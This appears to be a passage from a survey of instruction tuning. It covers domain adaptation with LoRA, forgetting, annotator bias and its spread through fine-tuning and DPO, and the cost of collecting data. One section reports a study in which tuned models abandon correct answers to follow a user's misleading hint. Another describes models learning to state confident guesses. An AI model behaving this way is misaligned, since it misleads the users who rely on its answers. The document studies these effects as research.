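Fitting a model to one court's tasks also improved its accuracy on another's. An earlier Llama model trained only on appeals-court tasks gained up to 18.8 points in accuracy on Supreme Court tasks. The gain peaked a fifth of the way through training, then fell to 11.3 points as training continued. The model's final accuracy on Supreme Court cases was about 31 points below that of Lawma 8B, which had trained on them.

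Broader legal models have mixed results, partly because their base models soon become outdated. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a Chinese legal benchmark on which two older legal models averaged 0.37 and 0.45, compared with 0.75 for Gemini 3 Pro. However, the best of the paper's newly trained models scored 0.689 on the part that requires precise knowledge of the law, above Gemini 3 Pro's 0.644.

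In *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026), a model trained for labour law averaged 0.68 over 12 tasks, compared with 0.61 for the best general models and 0.29 for the best earlier legal model. It was strongest at classification and recalling the law, but worse than leading general models at finding the parties' claims and the main points in dispute.

### A financial case with LoRA

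Training all of a model's weights requires a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. A layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix (a grid of weights) W₀, which LoRA replaces with

W = W₀ + γBA

B and A are narrow matrices whose product has the same size as W₀, and γ is a fixed number that scales their effect. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a width, or rank, of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so together they contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. Developers can store B and A separately as an "adapter" and swap one adapter for another.

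In *FinLoRA*, Wang, Patel and colleagues (2025) used this method to fit Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to finance. They trained nine adapters, each for a different category of task, on 15 public datasets and four new ones. For the new datasets, they used templates to write questions about the annual reports of 30 large US companies. Training took about 15 hours on four graphics cards and cost an estimated $15.50.

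| Test | Llama before | Llama with LoRA | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying names in financial text | 48.9 | 98.1 | 52.1 |
| Calculating a ratio from a company's report | 27.3 | 98.7 | 83.6 |
| Questions for a financial analysts' exam, level I | 13.3 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Judging the tone of news (NWGI) | 43.9 | 54.2 | 66.6 |
| Tagging numbers in reports (FNXL) | 3.6 | 23.6 | 42.4 |
| Average over all tests | 37.1 | 74.7 | 63.4 |

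On average, a small, cheaply trained model beat GPT-4o, a leading general model in 2024. But it scored 12 points lower than GPT-4o on NWGI, despite training on 12,900 examples from that dataset, and 19 points lower on FNXL, the only dataset that contributed no training examples. The large average gain is therefore mainly evidence of how the model performs on familiar tasks.

The model probably improved on the exam because it learned to give its answer in the form that the scoring program accepted. The original model scored only 13.3%, which is poor even for guessing, and 180 practice questions can hardly have taught it finance. Some practice questions may also have closely resembled the test questions.

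Answer format can account for nearly all of an apparent gain. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) describes small models fine-tuned on the law of Bangladesh and tested on 199 exam questions. The gain was 50% when scoring accepted only answers in the exact format taught in training, but 3% when the researchers limited the models to the permitted answers. This problem, which Kung and Peng also found in general instruction tuning, is a strong reason to check how a study scored its untuned model.

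### Legal and medical tasks with 64 examples

Kim and colleagues, who made the CoT Collection, tested whether general instruction tuning prepares a model for a field with little data. They used two legal datasets, LEDGAR (classifying contract clauses) and CaseHOLD (identifying what a court decided), and two medical ones, MedNLI (deciding what follows from a clinical note) and PubMedQA (answering questions about medical research). For each dataset, they trained on 64 randomly chosen examples and averaged the results of three runs.

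Their own model, CoT-T5, was Flan-T5 with further training on written reasoning. Both models in the table have 11 billion parameters, and the researchers used LoRA to train 4.7 million added weights. The other two systems, from 2022 and 2023, were given solved examples in the prompt instead.

| Model and method | LEDGAR | CaseHOLD | MedNLI | PubMedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, trained on answers | 55.3 | 64.9 | 75.9 | 70.3 | 66.6 |
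| Flan-T5, trained on reasoning and answers | 52.1 | 65.5 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 65.2 |
| CoT-T5, trained on reasoning and answers | 56.1 | 68.3 | 78.0 | 73.4 | 69.0 |
| Claude, with examples in the prompt | 55.7 | 57.2 | 75.9 | 54.6 | 60.9 |
| ChatGPT, with examples in the prompt | 51.7 | 32.1 | 70.5 | 65.6 | 55.0 |

CoT-T5 had the highest score on all four datasets. The comparison with Claude and ChatGPT is uneven because the legal and medical texts were too long for all 64 examples to fit in those models' prompts. Current models accept much longer prompts.

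Adding reasoning to the 64 examples lowered Flan-T5's average slightly, so reasoning helped only the model already trained on it across many other tasks. In *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (2026), Qwen3-8B also did better on financial tasks after training on labels alone than on labels with a larger model's reasoning. Summarising the reasoning made the model's confidence more accurate, but still less accurate than it was after training on labels alone. For a classification task, a developer should probably try labels alone before paying for explanations.

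### Mixing in tasks from outside the field

In *Diversification Catalyzes Language Models’ Instruction Generalization To Unseen Semantics*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2025) found that a balanced mix of tasks from inside and outside the field improved specialist models more than additional examples from the field did. This suggests that a developer with a fixed budget may do better by spending some of it on tasks from outside the field.

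The main evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' 2024 programming experiments, in which CodeQwen did best when a tenth of its examples were general requests. Replacing half of those requests with reasoning examples from the CoT Collection raised the average slightly further, from 68.1% to 68.5%. But when 15% of the data came from outside programming, the same change lowered the average from 67.9% to 67.1%.

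They repeated the test with 75,000 examples and a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model, this time training all the weights.

| Programming examples | General requests | Reasoning examples | Average on four programming tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75,000 | 0 | 0 | 66.4% |
| 74,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 68.1% |
| 72,500 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 68.4% |
| 60,000 | 15,000 | 0 | 67.2% |
| 60,000 | 7,500 | 7,500 | 65.9% |

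A small share of outside tasks raised the average by about two points, but a mixture with 20% outside tasks could lower it. The best share differed between experiments, and the researchers give no way to predict it. Differences of half a point are too small to rank the mixtures reliably. These results support trying a few percent of varied outside data. However, they come from programming, and medicine or law may need a different mixture.

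### Forgetting and its remedies

Training on one field can make a model worse at others, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. A medical model that has become worse at arithmetic or following a requested format may be less useful even to doctors. *Baichuan-M1* (2025) reports that in preliminary experiments it was hard to improve a well-trained model's medical skills through continued pretraining without losing some general ability.

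The size of the loss varies. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports little to moderate forgetting after continued pretraining on code or mathematics. Larger models forgot less, and models trained on mathematics forgot more than those trained on code. Some of the loss was in instruction following, such as keeping to a format. Adding solved examples to the prompt partly made up for the loss, so some of the knowledge was still there but harder to draw out.

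Merging can recover much of the general ability a model loses when it is adapted to a field. *SPEAR-MM* (Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much each layer mattered to general benchmarks, then froze some layers or moved them back towards their original weights. A Llama 3.1 8B model adapted to finance this way kept 91.2% of its general ability, compared with 69.7% after ordinary continued pretraining. It also kept 94% of its gains in finance.

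Another remedy is to mix general text into the training data. For *LegalOne*, a family of Chinese legal models, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used about 100 billion tokens, 40% of them general. They did not have the original pretraining data, so they looked for text that the starting model already found easy to predict, on the assumption that it resembled that data. Their measure was perplexity, which is

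perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

A perplexity of 5 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Li and colleagues kept some low-perplexity text in every stage to limit forgetting, and discarded documents with a perplexity above 30, which were often poor. The finished models beat much larger general models on legal tasks, but that result does not show how much the general text contributed.

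LoRA may also limit the damage because it changes the model less. In the experiment with financial labels and Qwen3-8B, general abilities stayed close to those of the untuned model. In *FinLoRA*, Wang and colleagues found no forgetting on MMLU, but their original model scored only 22.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so this result cannot show whether training made the model worse.

### Training on facts the model does not know

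Fields such as medicine contain many facts that a general model has never learned. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that adding new facts through instruction tuning can increase false statements. They trained a model to answer factual questions and varied the share of answers that it did not already know. The model learned the new facts more slowly than the familiar ones, and as it learned them, it became more likely to give wrong answers to other questions.

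A likely explanation is that the training rewards the model for stating things it has no basis for. For example, a doctor may write a correct answer that includes the dose of a rare drug. If that dose did not appear in the model's earlier training data, giving it amounts to a confident guess, and the model may learn to guess about other drugs too.

Stopping training early reduced the harm because the model took longer to learn the new facts. Developers can also test the model before training and leave out the questions it answers incorrectly, or train it to express uncertainty on them. None of these steps gives the model the missing facts. Retrieval is safer for drug doses, recent court decisions and other facts that change or must be exact, because the developer can update the documents and the user can check them.

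## Annotator bias and how much of it reaches the model

Annotator bias is a systematic slant in the training data that comes from who the annotators are or from the instructions they received. The answers annotators write reflect their habits and opinions as well as facts. If most of them lean the same way, the model may learn to lean that way too.

Random error differs from bias because it has no consistent direction. Suppose annotators are asked to pick the better of two answers, and each independently picks the wrong one 10% of the time. A majority of three annotators will then be wrong only 2.8% of the time, and more votes will lower the rate further. But if all the annotators prefer longer answers, extra votes don't help, because they share the same bias.

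Annotators can also disagree for good reasons. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. An annotator who cares most about calming the user may prefer a reassuring answer, while one who cares most about expert advice may prefer an answer that sends the user to a doctor. But the labels can become biased if a company happens to hire only annotators who put reassurance first.

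### Who the annotators are

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia. A screening test measured how well candidates recognised sensitive content and how often they agreed with the researchers. In an earlier project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the 21 annotators who answered a voluntary survey were more likely to be White and American. A group like this can have blind spots that nobody in it notices. For example, American annotators asked to plan a school year will probably start it in August or September, although Australian schools start around the end of January.

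Ouyang and colleagues report that their annotators agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, when guessing would give 50%. Suppose there is a common judgement on each pair of answers, and each annotator independently matches it with probability p. Two annotators then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 0.726 when p is about 0.84, so each annotator would disagree with the common judgement about 16% of the time. We cannot tell from the agreement rate whether those disagreements are mistakes or real differences of opinion. The rate is also a poor measure of bias, because annotators who share a bias agree more often.

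The researchers tested whether the model had merely learned the original annotators' tastes by hiring new annotators who had produced no training data. The new group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. In another test, reward models trained on four groups of annotators predicted the choices of a fifth group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. Individual taste therefore seems to have had a small effect. But the new annotators came from the same two hiring platforms, so both tests could have missed a bias common to people on those platforms.

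The number of annotators can also give a false impression of variety. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a model that answers questions using a web browser, drew its data from 56 contractors, but five of them provided about half of it. A common way to adjust for this is to square each contractor's share of the data, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total. Even if the top five contributed equally and so did the other 51, the result is equivalent to only about 18 contractors doing equal amounts of work.

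### Patterns copied from the guidelines

Some biases come from the people who write the annotation guidelines. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, then listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that OpenAI's labelling instructions changed during the project, so early and late data may be biased differently.

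Examples in the guidelines can have a stronger effect than the rules. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets of questions or other text written by crowd workers. They found the most common wording pattern in each set of guideline examples, then searched for it in the data. On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the guideline examples and about 60% of the collected items. In one dataset about the duration of events, all three guideline examples began with "how long", and 88% of the workers' questions used the same phrase.

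"How long" is a natural way to ask about duration, so workers might have used it even without the examples. To check, Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students to write questions from the same guidelines, with and without the examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of questions written with the examples and 38% of those written without them. For a second dataset, the share of questions asking for a name fell from 32% with the examples to 8% without them. The test was small and the students were not typical crowd workers, but it is direct evidence that the examples caused much of the repetition.

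The patterns also affected what models learned. On six of the datasets, Parmar and colleagues trained two sizes of T5 only on items with the common pattern. The 220-million-parameter model averaged 8.6 points lower on test items without the pattern than on items with it, and the 770-million-parameter model averaged 4.5 points lower. Training on all the items reduced these gaps to 5.2 and 1.4 points. Size made little difference for BART, another family of models, where the gap after training on all the items was about five points at both sizes.

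### Each writer's habits

Annotators also have habits that don't come from the guidelines. For instance, one writer of multiple-choice questions might usually make the correct option the longest, and a model that recognises the writer could use this to guess the answer.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested for annotator bias with BERT, a small model that predates instruction tuning. They trained it on three datasets, with and without a label identifying who wrote each example.

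| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Accuracy without the writer's identity | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI (textual entailment) | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% |

Knowing the writer helped in every case, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p = 0.12). BERT could also learn to recognise the most productive writers from the text alone, but did poorly at this on MNLI.

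The researchers then tested BERT on examples by writers whose work was not in the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for all five groups of new writers than on random test sets of the same size. Each group had written at most about 130 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for only about half the groups.

To test whether new writers' questions were simply harder, Geva and colleagues took the five most productive writers in each dataset and moved 10% to 30% of each writer's questions into the training data. Accuracy on the rest of that writer's questions rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which would be unlikely if the questions were just hard. Accuracy barely changed in MNLI, which has far more examples and depends less on a few prolific writers.

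*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows that these habits are stable. It used two datasets in which four people labelled the same pairs of sentences and explained each choice. In a set of entailment questions, one annotator chose "neutral" most often, another chose "contradiction" most often, and a third wrote the longest explanations.

An explanation depends mostly on the sentences it is about, which makes the writer hard to identify. The researchers therefore took the embedding R of each label and explanation and removed the part that pointed in the same direction as the embedding Q of the sentences:

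R − (R · Q)Q

Q has length 1, so R · Q measures how far R points in Q's direction. A simple classifier could then identify the writer from one annotation 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Given the average of 50 annotations by the same person, it was right 96.4% of the time. A habit that is hard to see in one answer can therefore be clear across the whole dataset, which is what a model trains on.

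### Majority votes and single votes

Developers often combine several annotators' judgements into one label by majority vote. Suppose ten people judge whether jokes about a disability are acceptable. The three who have the disability object to every joke, and the other seven accept them all. The majority vote labels every joke acceptable, so the objections disappear from the data. Buyl and colleagues warn that relying on a single correct label can favour some people's views in this way.

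Using one annotator per item doesn't solve the problem. If a random member of the same group judged each joke, about 30% of the jokes would get the label "unacceptable". Nothing in those jokes would distinguish them from the rest, so the objections would look like random error. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons, and they acknowledge that this makes disagreements harder to find. They suggest that developers may want to give a minority's preferences more weight when a text particularly affects that group.

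### From a slanted pool to a slanted model

The argument that annotator bias produces a biased model has four steps:

1. The annotators share a slant.
2. The slant appears in the answers they write or prefer.
3. Training on those answers moves the model in the same direction.
4. Later training does not remove the slant.

The dataset studies support the first two steps, and the loss function gives a reason to expect the third. Supervised fine-tuning reaches its lowest loss when the model's probabilities match the shares in the data, so if 73% of the answers to a question take one side, the model does best by giving that side a probability of 73%. Software that always picks the most probable answer would then take that side every time.

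In a small direct test, Chen and colleagues used LoRA to train a separate version of the same model on each person's annotations of the same items. The fine-tuned models imitated their annotators better than models that only had 50 of the person's past annotations in the prompt. This shows that an annotator's habits can reach the model, but training on one person is an extreme case. In a normal dataset, the habits of different annotators partly cancel out, leaving mainly the shared ones.

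Preference training can amplify a bias that annotators share. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) signed pairs of answers with first names that suggested a gender and an ethnicity. They then simulated 60 annotators who, on average, would choose the answer with the favoured kind of name about 73% of the time if both answers were equally good. The model used both kinds of name equally often before training, but gave the favoured kind a probability of 96% after DPO.

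The mathematics of DPO explains how this can happen. If training treats an attribute as worth c units of quality, it multiplies the odds of an answer with that attribute by

e^(c/β)

β controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. An advantage of 1 unit corresponds to the annotators' 73%. With β = 0.5, it multiplies the odds by about 7.4 and takes the model from 50% to 88%, and a smaller β takes it further.

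A bias in a tuned model may not come from the annotators, because the base model has already learned from a huge amount of text written by people with biases. To find the source, researchers have to compare models before and after tuning, or change the tuning data while keeping the base model the same.

### Cognitive biases before and after tuning

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared base and tuned models on three errors that psychologists have studied in people:

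- **Certainty effect:** people often prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. When both options are risky, they tend to choose the one with the higher average value.
- **Decoy effect:** adding an option that is clearly worse than one of two others makes people more likely to choose the one it resembles.
- **Belief bias:** people judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. "All diamonds are gems, some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" sounds right, but the conclusion doesn't follow.

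For each error, the researchers compared prompts designed to trigger it with similar control prompts. The bias score is the difference in how often the model chose the target answer, which for belief bias is the logically correct one. A score of 1 is the strongest human-like bias, 0 is none, and a negative score is a bias in the opposite direction. Each table cell gives the base model's score, then the tuned model's.

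| Bias | GPT-3 and DaVinci-003 | T5 and Flan-T5 | Mistral and Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| Decoy effect, expensive target | −0.15 → −0.02 | 0.02 → −0.18 | 0.03 → 0.24 |
| Decoy effect, cheaper target | −0.17 → 0.08 | −0.15 → 0.20 | −0.05 → −0.03 |

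The certainty effect and belief bias rose in all three families. The decoy results were mixed, and some tuned models ended closer to zero than their base models. DaVinci-003, which scored 0.67 on the certainty effect, was also trained on human preferences. DaVinci-002, an earlier version without that training, scored only 0.24, so instruction tuning may not account for the whole rise.

The base models may have been biased despite their low scores. A model that picks options at random, or always picks the first, also scores close to zero. A model that can't follow an argument has no correct judgement for its beliefs to distort. Tuning may have made the models capable enough to show a bias they had already absorbed from pretraining text.

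### Swapping the tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this possibility by training two base models, OLMo (7 billion parameters) and T5 (11 billion), separately on two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and a 350,000-example sample of the Flan Collection. They trained each model on each dataset three times with different random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases in every resulting model.

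If the tuning data cause the biases, models with the same data should have similar scores. If the biases come from pretraining, models with the same base should. The researchers treated each model's scores as a point in space and measured the distances between points. They also calculated a silhouette score,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is a model's average distance from others in its group and b is its average distance from models in the other group. A score near 1 means clearly separate groups, and a score near 0 means the grouping explains almost nothing.

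| Models grouped by | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Tuning data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random assignment | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Models with the same base were about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, compared with 4% for models with the same tuning data. Even grouping by base model gave a low silhouette score (0.104), so neither grouping explains most of the variation. When the researchers compared responses to individual scenarios instead of one average per bias, tuning data also had a statistically significant effect, though a smaller one than the base model.

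These findings fit the earlier rise in bias after tuning. On one belief-bias measure, base OLMo and base T5 both scored close to zero, but after their original tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the datasets, most OLMo models still had negative scores and most T5 models still had positive ones. Tuning seems to bring out a bias whose direction depends largely on the base model.

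OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as pretraining text, so "base model" here covers all three. The team found the same grouping in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned on two datasets. Those base models are both decoder-only and have about 7 billion parameters, which makes architecture a less likely explanation. The main experiment used LoRA, which may have increased the base model's influence, but the Llama and Mistral versions had full fine-tuning.

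A more serious limit is that nobody knows how the cognitive biases of the people behind Tulu-2 and Flan differ. If both groups were equally prone to the certainty effect, swapping their data would not reveal that bias. In the experiment, the difference between these datasets mattered less than the difference between the base models, but a strongly slanted dataset might still have a substantial effect.

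### Opinions and the stage that sets them

Opinions seem to respond more to the tuning data. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (*Value Drifts*, 2025) followed the stances of four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models through training. They asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics (one question was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?") and had GPT-4o classify every answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92 of them.

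Researchers tuned the models on either WildChat, which contains real users' conversations with a chatbot, or the Alpaca dataset. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. The models' answers shifted in the same directions. On immigration, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of a neutral answer rose by 38 percentage points with WildChat and was near its peak after 9% of the training steps. With Alpaca, that probability rose by only one point, while the probability of a supportive answer rose by 15. Models wrote the answers in both datasets, so the slant did not come directly from human annotators, but the loss function treats human-written answers the same way.

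This is good evidence for the third step of the argument, since the same base model ended up with different stances depending on its training data. The result may differ from that of the swap experiment because the studies measured different things. An answer about immigration often states an opinion, so training on it changes the probability of that opinion. But few training answers involve a choice between a gamble and a certain reward.

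Bhatia and colleagues then tested the fourth step by training the models further on two common preference datasets. They conclude that this changed the models' stances very little. But with one method, SimPO, support rose by 27 points on climate change and 18 on immigration, more than the 15-point rise from tuning on Alpaca. The largest change with DPO or PPO, the reinforcement-learning method behind InstructGPT, was 20 points.

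Standard preference data may have a limited effect because the better and worse answers often differ in style but take the same position. To test this, the researchers generated pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When training favoured the supporting answers on immigration, DPO raised support by 53 points and SimPO by 15, while PPO did not change it. Preference training can therefore reverse or strengthen a slant if the paired answers take opposing positions and the method changes the model enough. The study did not test pretraining, so it cannot show how much of a model's final stance was already in the base model.

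### Political questions and agreement with the user

Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, compared base and tuned models on political questions. A base model often fails to answer a bare yes-or-no question, so they first gave it a politician's answers to 60 other questions. The model then had to predict that person's answer to a new one. They repeated this for 192 members of the Swiss parliament and defined bias as

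bias = average predicted probability of "yes" − share of politicians who answered "yes"

Tuning hardly changed the average size of the bias over seven statements in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, which went from 9.2 to 9.4 percentage points. But the bias changed direction on the statement that it is best for a child if one parent stays at home. The base model overestimated agreement by 21 points, and the tuned model underestimated it by 27. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the estimate for the same statement went from 18 points too high to 29 too low, and the average size of the bias rose from 12.8 to 28.7 points.

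Haller and colleagues describe the effect of tuning as relatively small in most cases, but these results show that it can be large for a particular question or model. Their measure compares models with Swiss politicians, who are not a neutral standard. The measure is still useful for comparing a base model with its tuned version, because both are compared with the same politicians.

The contrast is much sharper for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what a user suggests. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is C. They counted how often a model answered correctly without the cue but followed the cue when it was present.

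| Model family | Switched answers, base model | Switched answers, tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

A model can only switch from a correct answer if it gave one first, so these counts favour base models that answer fewer questions correctly. This is unlikely to explain differences of 25-fold or more. Qwen2.5 is a real exception. Its developers used instruction-tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, which may have taught the base model similar habits, but Gupta and colleagues could not test this.

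Tuning clearly made four of the five model families more suggestible, but annotator bias may not be the cause. Annotators may have rewarded answers that agreed with the user, or training a model to use everything in its prompt may also make it use misleading hints. The tuned versions had been through several stages of training, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of those stages.

### Broader pools and better guidelines

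Hiring a wider range of people is the most obvious remedy, though it costs more. Ouyang and colleagues kept their team small because it was easier to communicate with. New annotators only help if they do a meaningful share of the work, as the WebGPT figures show. They also have little effect if a majority vote removes their views. Opening feedback to all users, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, reaches people in many more countries, but those who choose to give feedback may still be unrepresentative.

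Geva and colleagues recommend using different annotators for the training and test sets. This stops a model from getting a high score by learning the habits of a few annotators, though it does not remove bias. The test annotators should also come from a different source, or they may share the same biases.

Changing the guidelines is cheaper. In Parmar and colleagues' experiment, removing the examples cut the most common patterns by 30 and 24 percentage points. Adding more examples may not work, because some datasets with relatively long lists of examples had the most copying. They suggest showing each annotator a different random selection from a growing pool of examples. Removing all guidance is also risky, since *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) names a lack of guidelines as a cause of annotation bias. It recommends that experts check the instructions and that someone review a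 sample of the results.

### Annotator records and statistical correction

Developers can only study disagreement if they keep each person's judgements instead of a combined label. They can then check whether a few people produce most of the data, and whether one group consistently objects to something that others accept. They can also weight a group's votes or train different versions of a model for groups with different values, an option Ouyang and colleagues discuss. But replacing names with numbers may not protect the annotators' privacy, since Chen and colleagues could usually tell four people apart by their writing.

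Records also make it possible to estimate bias and subtract it. In Ferrara and colleagues' method, BA-DPO, the probability that annotator k prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

P = σ(r₁ − r₂ + θₖ(δ₁ − δ₂))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The r terms are the qualities of the two answers, and δ is 1 if an answer has a given attribute, such as being long, and 0 otherwise. θₖ measures how much annotator k favours that attribute. If both answers are long, the bias term disappears and the vote counts as it would in ordinary DPO. If a biased annotator chooses a long answer over a short one, the method attributes part of the choice to bias, so the model learns less from it.

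In the experiment with signatures, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift that ordinary DPO had caused. The researchers also tested it on 30,847 judgements by 227 real annotators, who tended to prefer longer answers. It removed about half of the increase in length, and a judge found no loss of quality. The method worked on models with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters.

The method corrects only for attributes that developers think to name. When the researchers corrected for just one of the two attributes in the signatures, the other remained, along with part of the first. The method also needs choices between pairs of answers, so developers cannot apply it directly to the written demonstrations used in instruction tuning.

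Votes cannot reveal a bias that all the annotators share. Suppose long answers beat short ones 73% of the time. Long answers may be better by 1 unit, or they may be no better and all the annotators may favour length by 1 unit. Both explanations predict the same votes. The data can show that one annotator favours length more than another, but not which of them is right.

Someone therefore has to decide how often the model should show the attribute, which Ferrara and colleagues call "a normative decision". For names that suggest an ethnicity, most people would probably say the name should not affect an answer's score. The right length is harder to decide, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. Political stances are harder still. A developer could aim for neutrality, the views of the model's users or the views of a whole population, and each choice would make different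 annotators look biased.

By default, BA-DPO keeps the attribute as common as it was before preference training. This default is also a choice, because the model may already have learned a slant from its demonstrations by then.

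## What human-written instruction data cost

Hiring a wider range of annotators may reduce bias, but it adds to the cost of data that are already expensive. A developer first pays people to define each task, write the guidelines, prepare a few examples and train the annotators. The annotators then write instructions and answers, which other people review. The developer also pays for examples that fail the review and are not used to train the model.

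### The price of one example

If w is the cost of writing an example, r is the cost of reviewing it and a is the share that reviewers accept, each usable example costs

p = (w + r) / a

Suppose an annotator who earns $50 an hour spends 12 minutes writing an example, and a reviewer on the same pay spends six minutes checking it. Writing costs $10 and review costs $5. If reviewers reject a quarter of the examples, each usable one costs $15 / 0.75, or $20, and only half of that pays for writing it.

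The budget for a whole dataset is

B = T(c + np)

where T is the number of tasks, c is the cost of setting up each one, and n is the number of examples per task.

### Many small tasks or a few large ones

The prices in the following table are invented for illustration. A developer has $1 million, pays $20 per example, and can buy either 64 or 256 examples of each task. In the Super-NaturalInstructions experiments, scores on unseen tasks levelled off at 64 examples per task, while each doubling of the number of tasks added about 2.3 points. The last column uses that 2.3-point gain to estimate how many points the 192 extra examples per task would have to add to make up for covering fewer tasks.

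| Set-up cost per task | Tasks with 64 examples each | Tasks with 256 examples each | Gain needed from the extra examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 675 | 187 | 4.3 points |
| $5,000 | 159 | 98 | 1.6 points |
| $20,000 | 46 | 39 | 0.5 points |

When a task costs $200 to set up, buying many tasks with few examples each is clearly better. When setup costs $20,000, buying four times as many examples of each task means giving up only seven tasks, so even a small benefit from the extra examples would justify them. If the extra examples bring no benefit, the developer should buy more tasks instead, whatever the setup cost.

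They may still help with tasks such as mathematics. The trend of 2.3 points per doubling is only a rough guide here, because the experiments covered 128 to 757 tasks and two rows of the table fall partly or wholly below that range.

### Reused datasets and unpaid writers

Wei and colleagues avoided most of these costs when they made FLAN. They expected that creating many tasks from scratch would be "resource-intensive", so they reused public ones. Other people had already paid for the labels, so the cost per example was close to zero, and the main set-up cost was writing the templates. This let them take up to 30,000 examples from each dataset.

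Unpaid volunteers can write new examples, but the work is still considerable. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a public dataset of conversations built by more than 13,500 volunteers, who completed over 625,000 small tasks. About a quarter of the tasks produced a message, for a total of 152,867 messages in 35 languages. In most of the others, volunteers labelled or ranked what someone else had written.

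A fairly small part of the work was rejected. In a sample of 74,781 messages, volunteers and moderators had removed 3,422 (4.6%), some only because they replied to a deleted message. More was lost because it was unfinished. Writing opening prompts was so popular that a lottery had to choose which ones to continue, and 52,159 prompts, about a third of all messages in the dataset, had no reply and so were no use for instruction tuning.

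Databricks, a software company, had its own staff write the Dolly dataset, so it paid for the work through their salaries. Other projects can reuse such data at little cost. For example, in *Aya Dataset*, Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) chose 200 Dolly prompts that made sense across cultures and machine-translated them into 101 languages to use as a test.

Most of the Aya project's own data came from volunteers. Over about a year, 2,997 people in 119 countries registered, and the project released 204,114 pairs of instructions and answers in 65 languages. The average contributor was active on five days. If everyone who registered took part, they worked about 15,000 active days in total and produced roughly 14 released pairs per active day, although an active day may have been only a few minutes.

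The project also took work to set up and review. The team built a website that worked on phones and computers, and loaded it with about a million machine-translated examples for people to correct. Volunteers edited one another's examples, and others then rated the edits. The edited versions make up almost a third of the released data. Review was necessary because not everyone understood the format. One contributor submitted 3,684 entries that gave part of a text as the instruction and the rest as the answer, with no question or request.

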